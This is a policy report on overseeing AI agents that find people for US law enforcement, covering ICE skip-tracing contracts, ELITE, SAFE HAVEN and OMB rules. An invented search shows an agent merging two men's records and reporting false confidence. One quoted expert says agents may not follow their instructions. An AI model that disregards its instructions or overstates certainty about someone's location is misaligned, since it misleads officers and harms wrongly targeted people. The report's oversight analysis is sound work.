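# Oversight of AI agents that locate people for law enforcement

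## How AI agents find people, and what agencies have bought

Police forces and immigration agencies in the United States have begun to pay for AI agents that find people. An AI agent is software built on a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that is given a goal and chooses its own sequence of searches and other actions to reach it. Starting from a name and an old address, an agent can search commercial databases, vehicle records and social media, link the results, and return the person's probable home or workplace, which officers may then visit.

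The best documented buyer is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its two main branches are Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), which arrests and deports people, and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates crimes. Both have bought, or looked into buying, software for locating people. Local police are also customers. TRULEO, a company that sells AI agents to police departments, claims in a press release to have hundreds of agencies as users and says its agents can now analyse licence-plate readings.

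Attempts to control policing software are older than AI agents. Legislatures, courts, auditors and city councils already have purchasing rules, risk rules, surveillance laws, audits, limits on data, disclosure in court, lawsuits and human review, in which a person checks a system's output before anyone acts on it. Most of these were developed for software that did one fixed task when a person ran it, such as matching a face or scoring a neighbourhood. Whether they can work on a system that chooses its own searches, with little human checking, depends on how the system works and at which points people are involved.

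### From a name to an address to an arrest

Skip tracing means finding a person's current address or workplace from records, databases, online information and physical observation. Debt collectors and private investigators have long done it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets* (2026), and ICE now pays contractors to do it on a very large scale.

ICE's *Skip Tracing / Process Serving*, a request for information sent to industry in autumn 2025, describes how contractors locate people for the agency. ICE gives a contractor a batch of case files with identifying details and an address. The contractor searches electronically first, using any technology it chooses, and ICE recommends checking more than one source. If the address on file is wrong, the contractor looks for a new one, and can also send phone numbers, vehicles, property records and social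 media accounts. It may then send someone to look at the building. ICE wants a home address and accepts a workplace only if the home search fails. The contractor reports back within ninety days, with photographs and documents, and ICE can use the address to plan an arrest.

The agent returns a lead, which is a suggested person, address or link that officers may act on but that is not itself evidence. Officers can watch a house because of a lead, and whatever they see there becomes the next reason to act. Later observations can therefore hide an early mistake.

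HigherGov's *Skip Tracing Services* (2025), a copy of ICE's November 2025 solicitation on a site that tracks federal procurement, puts the whole docket at about 1.5 million cases and each contractor's share at about 50,000 last known addresses a month. During the bidding, ICE deleted a clause under which contractors might have worked inside DHS's own case systems. The Intercept's *ICE Hires Immigrant Bounty Hunters From Private Prison Company GEO Group* (2025) reported that ICE expected bidders to bring "their own internal skip tracing tools". Much of the searching therefore seems to happen on private companies' computers, with software that ICE did not choose.

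### What separates an agent from other search software

FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026) notes that there is no universal definition of an AI agent. The marketing is also unclear. Products are easier to distinguish by who chooses the next search, who decides which records belong to one person, and who sees the result before anyone acts on it than by the label "AI agent".

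| | Who chooses the next search? | Who decides which records belong to one person? | Who sees the result before anyone acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | The investigator | The investigator, helped by any matching the database company did earlier | The investigator, with the records open |
| Fixed scoring model | Nobody; the model takes the same kinds of input every time | Matching rules that the builders wrote in advance | Whoever receives the score, often without the records |
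| Chat assistant | The user, one prompt at a time | Mostly the user, from the answers | The user |
| AI agent | The software, from what it has just found | The software, as it goes along | Whoever the buyer's own rules require, which may be nobody |

The last column describes the organisation more than the software. A careful analyst can use an agent and open every source, or the same agent can produce a list that goes straight to a field office.

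The first two columns show where an agent differs in kind. Thomson Reuters sells an agent that works on top of CLEAR, its large records database. *CLEAR Investigate. Your questions answered* describes the steps. The user states an objective, and the software picks the sources, searches several at once, analyses relationships between the results, writes a summary and recommends what to do next. *The CLEAR difference in investigations* contrasts the agent, which plans a series of actions and changes the plan according to what it finds, with tools that respond to a single prompt. Both documents are Thomson Reuters sales copy, which explains the design clearly but is not evidence of performance.

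That design makes an agent harder to check than a fixed scoring model. When a fixed model is wrong, it is wrong in the same way each time, so a tester can run it on a thousand known cases and count the errors. An agent may take different steps from one person to the next. Todd Jacobs of the Theia Institute, a think tank in Washington, told FedScoop that even the companies that build agents cannot guarantee how the agents will carry out a task or, in some cases, that they will follow their instructions.

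The best account of any particular search is its action log, which records the agent's instructions, searches, sources, results and intermediate conclusions. Thomson Reuters already promises customers source material and a record of the AI's actions with every answer. In its request to industry, ICE wanted a written description of each physical visit, including the time spent travelling, and time-stamped photographs. It set out no comparable requirement for the electronic search that led to the visit.

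### An invented search

No agency or company ran the following search, and its people, addresses and scores are fictional.

ICE sends a contractor a file on Daniel Reyes, born 9 March 1988, last known address 41 Alder Street, Toledo, Ohio. An analyst gives the file to an AI agent with a single instruction to find Reyes's current home.

1. The agent queries a data broker, a company that collects personal data from many sources and sells access to it. Because the old address is in Ohio, the agent limits the query to Ohio. Two records come back. One has the full birth date and ends at Alder Street in 2021. The other has the same name, a birth year of 1988 with no day or month, and a rented flat in Columbus from 2021 onwards.

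2. The agent links the records. The names match, the years match, and one address history begins where the other stops. From here on it treats Reyes of Toledo and Reyes of Columbus as one man. They are two. The Columbus man is a US citizen, born in November 1988. The Toledo man moved to Indiana, and the record that would show this, with his full birth date on it, lies outside the Ohio filter.

3. The agent finds a car registered to the Columbus man and searches licence-plate readings for it. On six weekends the car stood overnight at 212 Birch Road. No camera covers the street where he rents his flat.

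4. On social media the agent finds a woman named Reyes who posts family pictures from Birch Road and tags her brother Daniel.

5. The agent returns 212 Birch Road as the current home of Daniel Reyes, with a score of 94 out of 100 and a short summary: commercial, vehicle and social media data all match.

Birch Road is the sister's house. The Columbus man visits at weekends. The Toledo man has never been there.

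The answer contains one mistake about identity and another about residence, and the score reflects neither. The three kinds of data match because they all describe the Columbus man, which is no evidence that he is the man in ICE's file. The chance that the man in the file lives at Birch Road is roughly the chance that the linked records are his, multiplied by the chance that the address is right if they are. Suppose the first chance is 50% and the second is 94%, the score the officer sees. The chance that he lives there is then about 0.5 × 0.94, or 47%.

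A visit to the house might make things worse. If the contractor sends somebody on a Saturday, when the car is in the drive, that person could photograph it and add the picture to the file, where it would seem to support the mistaken link.

A tired investigator with an ordinary records database could have made both errors, and people with common names suffered from them long before language models existed. But the investigator would have seen that a birth date was missing when joining the two records. The analyst who receives the agent's answer sees only an address, a score and a paragraph of text. To discover the missing birth date, the analyst would have to open the action log, if the contractor kept one, and would need a reason to check a result that scored 94. Errors also add up at high volume. In a monthly batch of 50,000 addresses, an error rate of 2 per cent (a figure chosen only for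 illustration) would give ICE 1,000 wrong addresses from a single contractor.

### What the agencies have bought

ERO's deal with AI Solutions 87 is the purchase that most resembles the invented search. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* reported in December 2025 that ICE had paid the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company claims on its website that its agents "deliver rapid acceleration in finding persons of interest and mapping their entire network", meaning their family members and other associates. It also holds one of the nationwide skip-tracing contracts (HigherGov, 2025). Mapping relatives makes sense for a tracer because people who move often stay with family, but it also fills the search with other people's addresses. Biometric Update's *ICE’s contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* warns that such tools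 can pull relatives, roommates and casual acquaintances into an enforcement file even though they have done nothing wrong.

More is public about ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which ICE bought from the data-analysis company Palantir. DHS lists it as *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* in its AI use-case inventory, the list of AI uses that every federal agency must publish. According to the inventory, ICE has used the tool since June 2025. Commercial language models extract addresses from the messy text of rap sheets and warrants, and ERO officers review the resulting leads and decide which ones to use. DHS limits the language models to this extraction, which is part of its case for classing ELITE as not "high-impact".

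404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, reports on a user guide that describes, besides extraction, a map of potential deportation targets, a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's address. An officer can draw a shape on the map to list the people inside it, or look up up to fifty people at once. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, the immigration service USCIS and a source the guide calls CLEAR, which may be the Thomson Reuters database, though 404 Media could not confirm this. The score depends on where an address came from and how recent it is. Examples in the guide include scores of 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100.

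Those two factors measure the quality of a record, not whether it belongs to the right person, and officers seem to read the score as the chance that the person is at the address. An ICE officer who testified about an October 2025 raid in Woodburn, Oregon, said that ELITE shows how many people live in an area and "what's the likelihood of them actually being there". The officer said that a house with one pin and a likelihood of about 10 per cent is not worth the trip, but added that no score amounts to certainty. The guide includes an instruction to check each target before acting. But the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which keeps a dated record of federal immigration measures, notes a passage in the guide under which officers may need to switch off normal safeguards during "special operations" against groups chosen by ICE's leadership.

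On this evidence, ELITE is not an agent, because officers choose the searches, a fixed formula rates the addresses, and a language model reads documents. An ICE official credits the agency's Palantir targeting system with arrests at four out of five locations. The published material does not explain how ELITE decides that an address from a health agency and an address from a warrant belong to one person, the step that went wrong in the invented search.

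It is less clear whether Project SAFE HAVEN uses an AI agent. HigherGov (2026) lists a one-year, $12.2 million contract that ICE awarded without competition to Edge Ops in April 2026, to support HSI in tracking criminal and terrorist organisations. Jacobin's *ICE Just Signed a $12 Million Deal to Track Migrants With AI* reports that the company advertised a "question-based AI interface" that draws on constant passive data collection to map a person's habitual places and routes. The procurement papers also describe profiles that link a target's Wi-Fi connections, phone and smartwatch. The interface could be an agent or only a chat assistant. Human analysts could also be answering the questions, because ICE's earlier planning notice, HigherGov's *HSTF*, called for an "analytic cell" that could do real-time targeting, which sounds more like a staffed service than software.

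There is also reason to doubt that the product matches its advertising. In a May 2026 letter to ICE, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) summarized findings by reporters at The Lever. The portrait Edge Ops used for its lead computer scientist was a stock photograph, and a business that the company named as a user of its technology had never heard of it. The founders had incorporated Edge Ops in 2014 to own a sailboat, and it had no other federal contract. After the first news reports, Edge Ops removed every mention of SAFE HAVEN from its website, according to Jacobin's *An ICE Surveillance Vendor Is Misleading the Public* (2026). Rules based on SAFE HAVEN's public description might therefore not fit the actual product.

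Latin Times lists the contract's written safeguards as human oversight of AI-assisted decisions, documentation of AI-generated outputs, and a ban on using AI as the sole basis for enforcement. Documentation of outputs is less complete than an action log. In the invented search, it would have included Birch Road and the 94, but not the Ohio filter or the missing birth date.

HSI may go further. *ICE Eyes Major Nationwide Expansion With Up to 1,500 Analysts* (Rahman and Gooding, December 2026) describes procurement records for up to 1,500 contractor analysts at nearly thirty locations, with "agentic AI" among the specialisms. The AI specialists would search and connect large amounts of investigative data, identify patterns and possible leads, and help draft intelligence reports. ICE wants people to check the important AI findings and government officials to keep the final say over targeting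 and enforcement. It does not seem to have decided which findings count as important. That choice matters a great deal because an important decision can look routine, as the decision to link two records in Ohio would have. ICE is still doing market research and has not committed to a contract. Companies have until 7 January 2027 to reply.

Agents also need data to search, and ICE is buying that separately. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a $125 million contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services for a monitoring and alert system that can cover a million people. In its market research, ICE had asked for data including court records, social media posts, international travel data, geolocation and property records. Wilkinson does not connect the contract with CLEAR Investigate, the agent that Thomson Reuters sells to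 government investigators, but a customer with that range of data would have plenty for an agent to search.

### How autonomous the systems are

AI Solutions 87 advertises agents that find people. In December 2025, Biometric Update examined ICE's purchase from the company and concluded that the agency was probably buying a specialised analytical tool that speeds up work investigators used to do by hand, rather than a system that runs without human oversight. On this reading, the agents produce and enrich leads, while people watch houses and decide whom to arrest.

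The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the company describes how a lead is produced and Biometric Update mostly describes what happens to it afterwards. Software can choose every search and merge every record without having the power to arrest anyone. The agent in the invented search had no such power, but officers still went to the wrong house because of its lead. For oversight, it would be more useful to know whether the product really chooses its own searches, but neither account is strong evidence on that question. The company's claim is advertising, and Biometric Update reasoned from the contract's scope and the company's marketing without seeing the product at work.

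ICE's chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, has played down the agency's use of AI agents. "We are not using a lot of those features," Goetz told a conference in May 2026, adding that the agency was not planning to, FedScoop reported. Yet five months earlier, ERO had signed a contract with a company that sells little besides agents. Goetz may have meant something narrower by "agents" than the vendor does, or ICE may have made little use of the contract. Goetz may also have been speaking only of ICE's own computer systems, which would exclude anything a skip-tracing contractor runs on its own machines. This last explanation best fits ICE's instruction that contractors bring their own tools, though nobody at ICE has confirmed it. If it is right, an agency can truthfully report almost no use of agents while acting on addresses that agents found. HSI's market research, seven months later,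 suggests that part of ICE is now at least considering agents of its own.

The FBI has been more specific about what holds it back. Its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said at the same event that staff get excited about agentic workflows "and then we come back to reality", because the commercial tools, including some built for government, do not offer enough transparency. Noyes has no obvious motive to disparage the products, and the FBI can ask vendors for demonstrations and documents that outsiders will not get. If the FBI still cannot see enough of how an agent works to be comfortable with it, a city auditor or defence lawyer, who has less access, will find it much harder to judge one.

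Much of the information an overseer would need is not public. ICE has not disclosed which data sources the AI Solutions 87 software uses or how it works. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the American Immigration Council, an advocacy and research group, found that ICE has also not disclosed which databases contractors in the skip-tracing programme search, how anyone vets the information, or how errors might be corrected. The Intercept could not tell from the contract record whether ICE was paying one contractor, BI Incorporated, for investigators on the ground, software or both. Neither ICE nor its vendors have published an error rate for any of these tools. DHS says officers check ELITE's leads, but does not say how many they reject or how long they spend on each. When Wilkinson asked DHS what transparency and accountability measures would guard the Thomson Reuters system against misuse,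 a spokesperson declined to discuss "law enforcement sensitive methods".

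## Purchasing rules and contract terms

An agency has more power over a vendor just before it signs a contract than at almost any later time. It can still demand a demonstration, a list of data sources or a promise to keep records, and buy elsewhere if the vendor refuses. Auditors and defence lawyers usually get involved after the software is in use, and may ask for records that nobody agreed to keep.

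An agency can impose controls at several stages of a purchase. It first decides whether to buy at all. It can make vendors compete and use its solicitation (the document that invites bids) to require documentation, such as which databases an AI agent searches and how it decides that two records describe one person. Before accepting the product, the agency can test it on people whose addresses it already knows. The contract can give the agency a right to the data and action logs, allow audits, and forbid some searches, such as those of relatives' social media accounts. Payment terms determine which mistakes cost the contractor money. Before renewing the contract, the agency can review the results and decide to stop.

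In the hypothetical search for Daniel Reyes, a test on known cases might have shown how often the agent merged the records of two men with the same name. A contractual right to the agent's logs would have let ICE find the Ohio filter afterwards.

### Purchasing as policymaking

The law professor Catherine Crump argued in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016) that American cities often make surveillance policy simply by buying equipment. She studied Seattle, Oakland and San Diego, where federal grants helped pay for the technology, so local elected officials had little reason to look closely at what the police were getting. Seattle's police acquired drones this way, and the mayor ended the programme in 2013 after residents objected.

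Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger extended the argument to machine learning in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). This software contains choices that officials would otherwise have to make, such as how many false matches to accept in return for more true ones. If an agency buys the software as it buys office equipment, the vendor makes those choices and nobody has to give reasons for them. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat the choices as policy decisions, made with expert advice, public participation and written reasons, and to prefer systems whose output users can question.

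For example, the agent linked the two Reyes records on a name and a birth year. If it had to match the full birth date, it would find fewer people, and officers would go to fewer wrong houses. ICE could choose between these rules, but if a contractor brings its own software, the contractor chooses, perhaps without realising it. This choice deserves a public process because the people harmed by a bad rule have no part in the purchase. Most software licences do not deserve one, and requiring it for all of them would be slow.

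Agencies can also avoid most of the purchasing process, for example by accepting software for free. The Verge reported in 2018 that Palantir had for years given New Orleans predictive-policing software free of charge, so the deal never went through public procurement. Crump found that grants weaken the budget debate that might otherwise expose a purchase. An agency can also "piggyback" on a contract that another public body has already negotiated, which saves months but avoids questions that might have come up in a new solicitation. ICE seems to have done something similar in October 2025. HigherGov lists a skip-tracing order worth up to $33.5 million that ICE gave to Global Recovery Group, apparently under an existing government-wide contract, before ICE had opened its larger programme to bidders.

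In a sole-source award, the agency deals with one company and explains why no other is suitable. ICE bought SAFE HAVEN from Edge Ops this way. More than fifty companies responded to ICE's market research for the $125 million contract that went to Thomson Reuters, but later changes to the requirements left only Thomson Reuters, according to Wilkinson. ICE announced a sole-source purchase in July 2026 and withdrew it in August after feedback from the industry. The contract was then formally open to other companies, but ICE received only one offer.

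Biometric Update's *ICE to outsource decisions about what surveillance tools to buy next* describes ICE's plan to hire a contractor to identify gaps in ERO's technology and recommend tools to test or adopt. The contractor would have to stay neutral between vendors. ICE declined to give bidders a full inventory of ERO's systems and acknowledged that documentation for some of them may be incomplete. Without a complete list, neither ICE nor the contractor can easily tell whether a new tool fills a gap or duplicates one the agency already has.

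### How ICE bought skip tracing

ICE advertised the skip-tracing programme and received dozens of competing bids, so the programme is a better test of what ordinary purchasing rules can do.

According to The Intercept's *Blackwater Successor Hunts Immigrants for ICE* (2026), Politico reported in February 2025 that a group of military contractors, including Blackwater founder Erik Prince, had sent the White House a proposal for a "Skip Tracing Team" and cash bounties. ICE issued its request for information on 31 October, gave companies until 5 November to reply, and warned that it would probably not have time to answer their questions.

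At that stage ICE was considering assigning each contractor about 10,000 people to locate, with more batches of 10,000 to follow. It asked companies to comment on draft bonuses for verifying an address at the first attempt, reporting within 48 hours, finishing at least 90 per cent of cases on time, and making few errors.

The solicitation followed on 10 November, with a first deadline three days later. 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Spend $180 Million on Bounty Hunters to Stalk Immigrants* reported the budget that month. Dell Cameron's WIRED article *ICE Offers Up to $280 Million to Immigrant-Tracking ‘Bounty Hunter’ Firms* reports that the early plan guaranteed each contractor as little as $250 and capped its earnings at $90 million. On 19 November ICE dropped the overall cap, raised the maximum for each contract to $281.25 million and the minimum to $7.5 million, and moved the deadline to 24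 November. By then each contractor's monthly batch had reached about 50,000 names.

HigherGov's copy of the same amendment shows that ICE withdrew contractors' access to DHS case systems and deleted the only vetting rule in that passage, which required staff who used those systems to hold a public trust clearance, a type of government background check. Instead of giving contractors access, ICE would export case files and send them out. This protects the DHS systems, but the contractors still receive personal data.

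Federal records show 51 bids, although *DHS ICE awards $281M ERO Nationwide Skip Tracing Services IDIQ* (2025), from the contracting news site OrangeSlices, counts 52. ICE made its awards in mid-December. The winners include a consultancy, several military and intelligence contractors, private investigators and a subsidiary of the prison company GEO Group. Another winner helps staff agencies with janitors and groundskeepers, according to The Intercept's *10 Companies Have Already Made $1 Million as ICE Bounty Hunters* (2025). Scripps News' *Small companies score big contracts to search for undocumented immigrants* found that some winners had no record of government work and some gave homes or post office boxes as their main offices. ICE did not answer Scripps News' questions about how it chose the winners.

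OrangeSlices and Scripps News both list thirteen companies with December contracts. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents* lists fourteen that received orders in August 2026. One firm therefore seems to have joined after December or to be missing from the earlier lists.

They also disagree about the value, because the published figures measure different things. The $281 million in the OrangeSlices headline was the most that ICE planned to spend through any one contract. HigherGov's *DHS ICE Skip Tracing Services* lists a ceiling of $121.8 million for the whole programme, but HigherGov's *70CDCR26D00000005* shows that this is the ceiling for one contractor, BI Incorporated. The thirteen individual ceilings add up to about $1.23 billion, which agrees with Scripps News's total of $1.2 billion. Ten of them come from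 federal records, and the other three (for SOSi, Gravitas and Omniplex) come from The Intercept. The largest, $365.8 million for Capgemini Government Solutions in HigherGov's *70CDCR26D00000015*, is above the maximum that ICE had set in November, and the record does not include a reason.

A ceiling is only the most ICE may spend. The first orders totaled $19.0 million, or less than $1.5 million per company, far below the $7.5 million minimum in the solicitation. Either ICE changed the minimum before signing or it means to reach it through later orders.

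AI Solutions 87, the company that advertises AI agents, has a contract with a ceiling of $48,491,250, according to HigherGov's *70CDCR26D00000006*. Its first order was worth $636,500, about 1.3 per cent of the ceiling, according to Sweetspot's *AI SOLUTIONS 87 LLC*, a page of federal contractor data. It is probably not the only contractor using language models. The Intercept notes that SOSi's website mentions them in its government work, and another company that won a contract is called Response AI Solutions.

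The contracts kept some form of the bonuses. Cameron describes a fixed price per case plus bonuses for speed and accuracy, with companies proposing their own rates. According to the American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Private Bounty Hunters Use AI to Track Immigrants*, contractors earn a bonus for verifying a location within seven or fourteen days. The president of one small contractor told Scripps News that the company aimed to find as many people as possible to take advantage of the bonuses.

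On 26 August 2026 ICE ordered another $57.1 million of work, after the first orders had run until 14 May. *ICE triples its orders to the private firms hunting immigrants* (Isenberg, 2026), a republished report by Project Salt Box, found that the new orders were almost exactly three times as large as the first. Constellation's order, for example, rose from $767,469 to $2.3 million. If AI Solutions 87 also received an order three times as large as its first, the new order was worth about $1.9 million.

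These sums suggest that the contractors are working well below their stated capacity. Thirteen companies with 50,000 names each could handle 650,000 cases a month and finish the entire docket of 1.5 million in under three months. Even at an illustrative price of $100 a case, the August orders would pay for 571,000 cases, less than one month's work at full capacity. The 50,000 figure probably describes the scale ICE wants to be able to reach.

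August was also a natural time for ICE to check its contractors' work. It had months of results from every contractor and could have compared the addresses they sent with what its officers found there. It may have done so, but it tripled the orders without publishing an error rate. The increase did not require a new competition.

### What the White House requires of AI vendors

Since 2025, federal agencies have had special rules for buying AI, set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. The main one is memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by OMB's director (Vought, 2025). It covers solicitations issued from the end of September 2025, so it would cover ICE's November solicitation if buying skip tracing counts as buying AI.

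An agency buying an AI product must bring together a team to list the risks, and decide early whether the system is likely to count as high-impact AI, the category that triggers further safeguards under a companion memorandum. It must test the systems on offer as far as practicable. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the product, for instance every quarter, and the vendor must give it the access and time to do so. The agency must run its independent evaluations on test data that it has defined itself and that the vendor should not be able to see. Vendors may not use non-public agency data to train commercial models without explicit consent. OMB also encourages agencies to set performance standards and asks them, where practicable, to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system.

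These rules would fit well if ICE bought an agent as software for its own staff. ICE could test the agent on a thousand people whose addresses it already knew, and repeat the test after every update.

M-25-22 may not cover the AI used by a company that sells ICE an address. The memo applies to AI that agencies acquire or that others acquire on their behalf, but not to AI that a contractor uses "incidentally". Vought gives the example of AI that a contractor chooses to use although the government has not ordered it and the contract can be fulfilled without it. The skip-tracing programme closely fits that example. ICE asked for a verified address, left the technology to the contractor and said it would accept the contractor's recommendations. The solicitation calls for "automated and manual" research, but a contractor could meet that requirement with ordinary database queries.

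A reasonable counterargument is that AI Solutions 87's software is its main product, and few people would call it incidental to the work. The memorandum's example might illustrate incidental use without covering central optional tools. Still, ICE's reading is easier to support, because the example depends on whether the government required the AI, and in the published papers it did not.

Two other passages in M-25-22 mention AI that contractors use on their own initiative. The first requires agencies to have contract terms that secure compliance with privacy rules whenever a contractor's AI handles federal information about identifiable people, which includes ICE's exported case files. But the exclusion for incidental use applies to the whole memorandum, and OMB does not explain how it affects this requirement. The second passage requires agencies to consider whether a solicitation should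 make bidders disclose their use of AI, but an agency can comply by considering the question and deciding not to require disclosure.

HSI's planned contract for analysts would be harder to exclude from the testing and monitoring rules. HSI is asking for specialists in agentic AI, so the contractor would not be using agents merely by its own choice. The rules should apply unless ICE treats the tools as part of a national security system, which M-25-22 exempts.

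The second memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is dated 11 December 2025, four days before the skip-tracing awards. It carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" and covers large language models that agencies procure. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a document describing the model, system or data. They should also make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem.

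M-26-04 may come closer to covering the skip tracers than the older memorandum does. Its exclusion for contractors covers incidental use "for administrative purposes", and searching for a person's home is not an administrative purpose. Agencies must also ask about models built into other "products or services" they buy. But the core duties apply to solicitations and orders for a language model, and ICE would presumably argue that it ordered addresses rather than a model. The solicitation also came a month too early for the memorandum to apply, though the August orders did not.

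Even if M-26-04 applied, the documents it requires would describe the underlying model but very little of the search. They could not show which databases a contractor connected to the model or why it joined two records. One principle in the memorandum does bear directly on the Reyes case, because it requires language models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An agent that reports 94 out of 100 when half of a birth date is missing has not done so. Under this principle, an agency could refuse to pay for such answers at least until December 2027, when the memorandum expires unless OMB extends it.

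A third OMB memorandum, M-26-12, pushes agencies towards commercial products and services. According to GovWin's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* (2026), an agency that wants a custom product or service must first get approval from its senior procurement executive, and must justify keeping it when the contract is due for extension. Commercial purchases don't need this approval and should go faster.

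ICE bought skip tracing as a commercial item, so the programme would not face the extra review. For systems that locate people, scrutiny therefore depends on how unusual the product is on the market, even though the harm depends on what the agency does with the result. Commercial status can also make special terms harder to add. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, agencies buying commercial products have long had to keep mostly to clauses that the law requires or that are customary in the trade. A clause on action logs could still be allowed, because Thomson Reuters already promises customers a record of its AI's actions, which suggests that logs are becoming normal commercial practice.

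The policy also has advantages. When a product has many customers, an agency can compare prices and ask other users about errors. If ICE had been required to explain why no commercial product could replace SAFE HAVEN, the doubts about Edge Ops might have become known before the award.

### Can a contract control a method it leaves open?

Critics of the skip-tracing programme worry that when the government buys a result, nobody oversees how contractors get it. Sharon Bradford Franklin, a former chair of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, told Scripps News that outsourcing surveillance increases the risk of abuse and leaves "even less ability to have oversight". ICE's published papers support the worry. Contractors choose their own tools, and ICE told bidders, in correspondence reviewed by The Intercept, that they may subcontract work at their own discretion. ICE could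 in principle be paying for an AI agent that neither it nor its main contractor has examined.

In M-25-22, OMB strongly encourages "performance-based" contracts, in which the agency specifies the results it wants and measures whether it gets them. This approach suits AI agents, which may take a different route in every search, because the agency can notice that an address is wrong without understanding how the AI agent found it. But it works only if the agency penalizes the contractor for wrong addresses.

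Suppose a contractor earns an extra amount P for reporting a correct address and pays a penalty L for a wrong one. If the chance that the address is right is q, the contractor gains on average by reporting it when

q × P > (1 − q) × L, or, rearranged, q > L / (P + L).

With no penalty, L is zero and every guess is worth sending. 404 Media's *Contractor Recruiting People on LinkedIn to Physically Track Immigrants for ICE* describes a pilot that was to pay recruits $300 for each address. If P is $300, the penalty would have to be $2,700, nine times the payment, to make it unprofitable to report an address with less than a 90 per cent chance of being right. The draft bonuses in ICE's request for information rewarded "minimal errors" but included no penalty for a wrong address.

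The Reyes search shows a weakness in this scheme. The contractor sees a score of 94, takes it for a 94 per cent chance and reports the address, expecting to gain $120 on average. The true chance is 47 per cent, so the contractor loses an average of $1,290 each time it reports an address like this one. It will start to distrust the score, and to look for the missing birth dates behind it, once it has paid enough penalties. It will pay them only if ICE finds out which addresses were wrong and charges for them.

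Officers could record what they find at each address they visit, but they will not visit every one, so ICE could also check a random sample. If 2 per cent of 50,000 addresses were wrong, the error rate in a sample of 400 would usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. Better still, ICE could include people whose homes it already knows in each batch, without telling the contractor which ones they are. This is a version of the hidden test data in M-25-22, and it would work whether the contractor used an AI agent, a database or phone calls.

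An accuracy target is not enough, even when backed by a penalty. A contractor could meet a target of 98 per cent while most of its errors fell on people with common names. It could also find the right address by collecting data about a person's whole family, and the result would count towards the target. To control such collection, the contract needs to limit the searches and require a log that shows whether the contractor kept to those limits. These terms would have to bind subcontractors as well.

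ICE can write demanding data terms. Biometric Update reports that, in a contract for a company to advise ERO on new technology, ICE wanted to own all programme data and have access to it within 24 hours of a request, in a form that lets staff find and query individual items. The same clause in a skip-tracing contract would give ICE the Ohio filter and the missing birth date. The final contracts may contain something like it, but they are not public. Judging by the published documents, the critics are right about the skip-tracing purchase, but wrong if they mean that buying a result always has this effect.

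Under tougher terms, careful contractors would charge ICE more, take longer and return more cases unsolved. An agency that wants quick arrests might see that as failure. ICE chose to pay bonuses for answers within one or two weeks, which encourages contractors to put speed ahead of care.

### Bans by AI developers

The company that built the underlying model can also impose limits, even if it never deals with the police. Most large AI developers publish usage policies, and some of these restrict surveillance. Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had annoyed White House officials by turning down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because its policy did not allow domestic surveillance.

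The dispute grew in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. That month the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, proposed a contract clause requiring AI vendors to license their systems for any lawful government purpose.

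The government argues that elected officials and the law, rather than a private company, should decide what agencies may do. A vendor that can switch off a tool during an investigation also poses a practical risk. Developers can reply that surveillance law was written for slower searches and that any seller may decline a sale. A clause of the kind proposed would remove one of the few limits on use that do not depend on the purchasing agency's wishes.

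Such bans would have only a limited effect on skip tracing. A developer can enforce its policy only if it learns what a customer is doing, and a contractor may reach the model through a cloud company or a reseller. Vought acknowledges in M-26-04 that agencies often buy models through such intermediaries and get less information that way. A contractor that loses access to one model can switch to another, or download one and run it on its own computers, where the developer cannot see or stop the searches.

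## Risk rules for government AI in the United States and Europe

Purchasing rules mostly matter while an agency is choosing a product and writing the contract. Risk rules apply to the agency's later use of the product, so they can cover an AI agent that the agency bought badly, received for free or reaches through a contractor. The risk rules for government AI in the United States and the European Union both reserve their main safeguards for the uses they class as most dangerous, so the safeguards a system gets depend largely on how an agency or vendor classifies it.

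### High-impact AI

The American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum that OMB issued in April 2025 and numbered M-25-21. Most of it is meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI, but it also sets conditions for "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on safety or on rights, including privacy and civil liberties.

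Vought also lists purposes for which agencies must presume that such AI is high-impact. The law enforcement purposes include "identification of criminal suspects", "social media monitoring", "tracking of non-governmental vehicles over time in public spaces" and "physical location-monitoring or tracking of individuals". An agent that traces people could do several of these in one search, as happened in the invented Reyes search.

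An official can overturn the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision, with its justification.

Before deploying AI for a high-impact use, an agency must test the system under realistic conditions. If the agency cannot see the code or the model, it may test the system by sending queries and studying the answers, as it would have to do with most commercial agents. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data, and its likely effects on privacy and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

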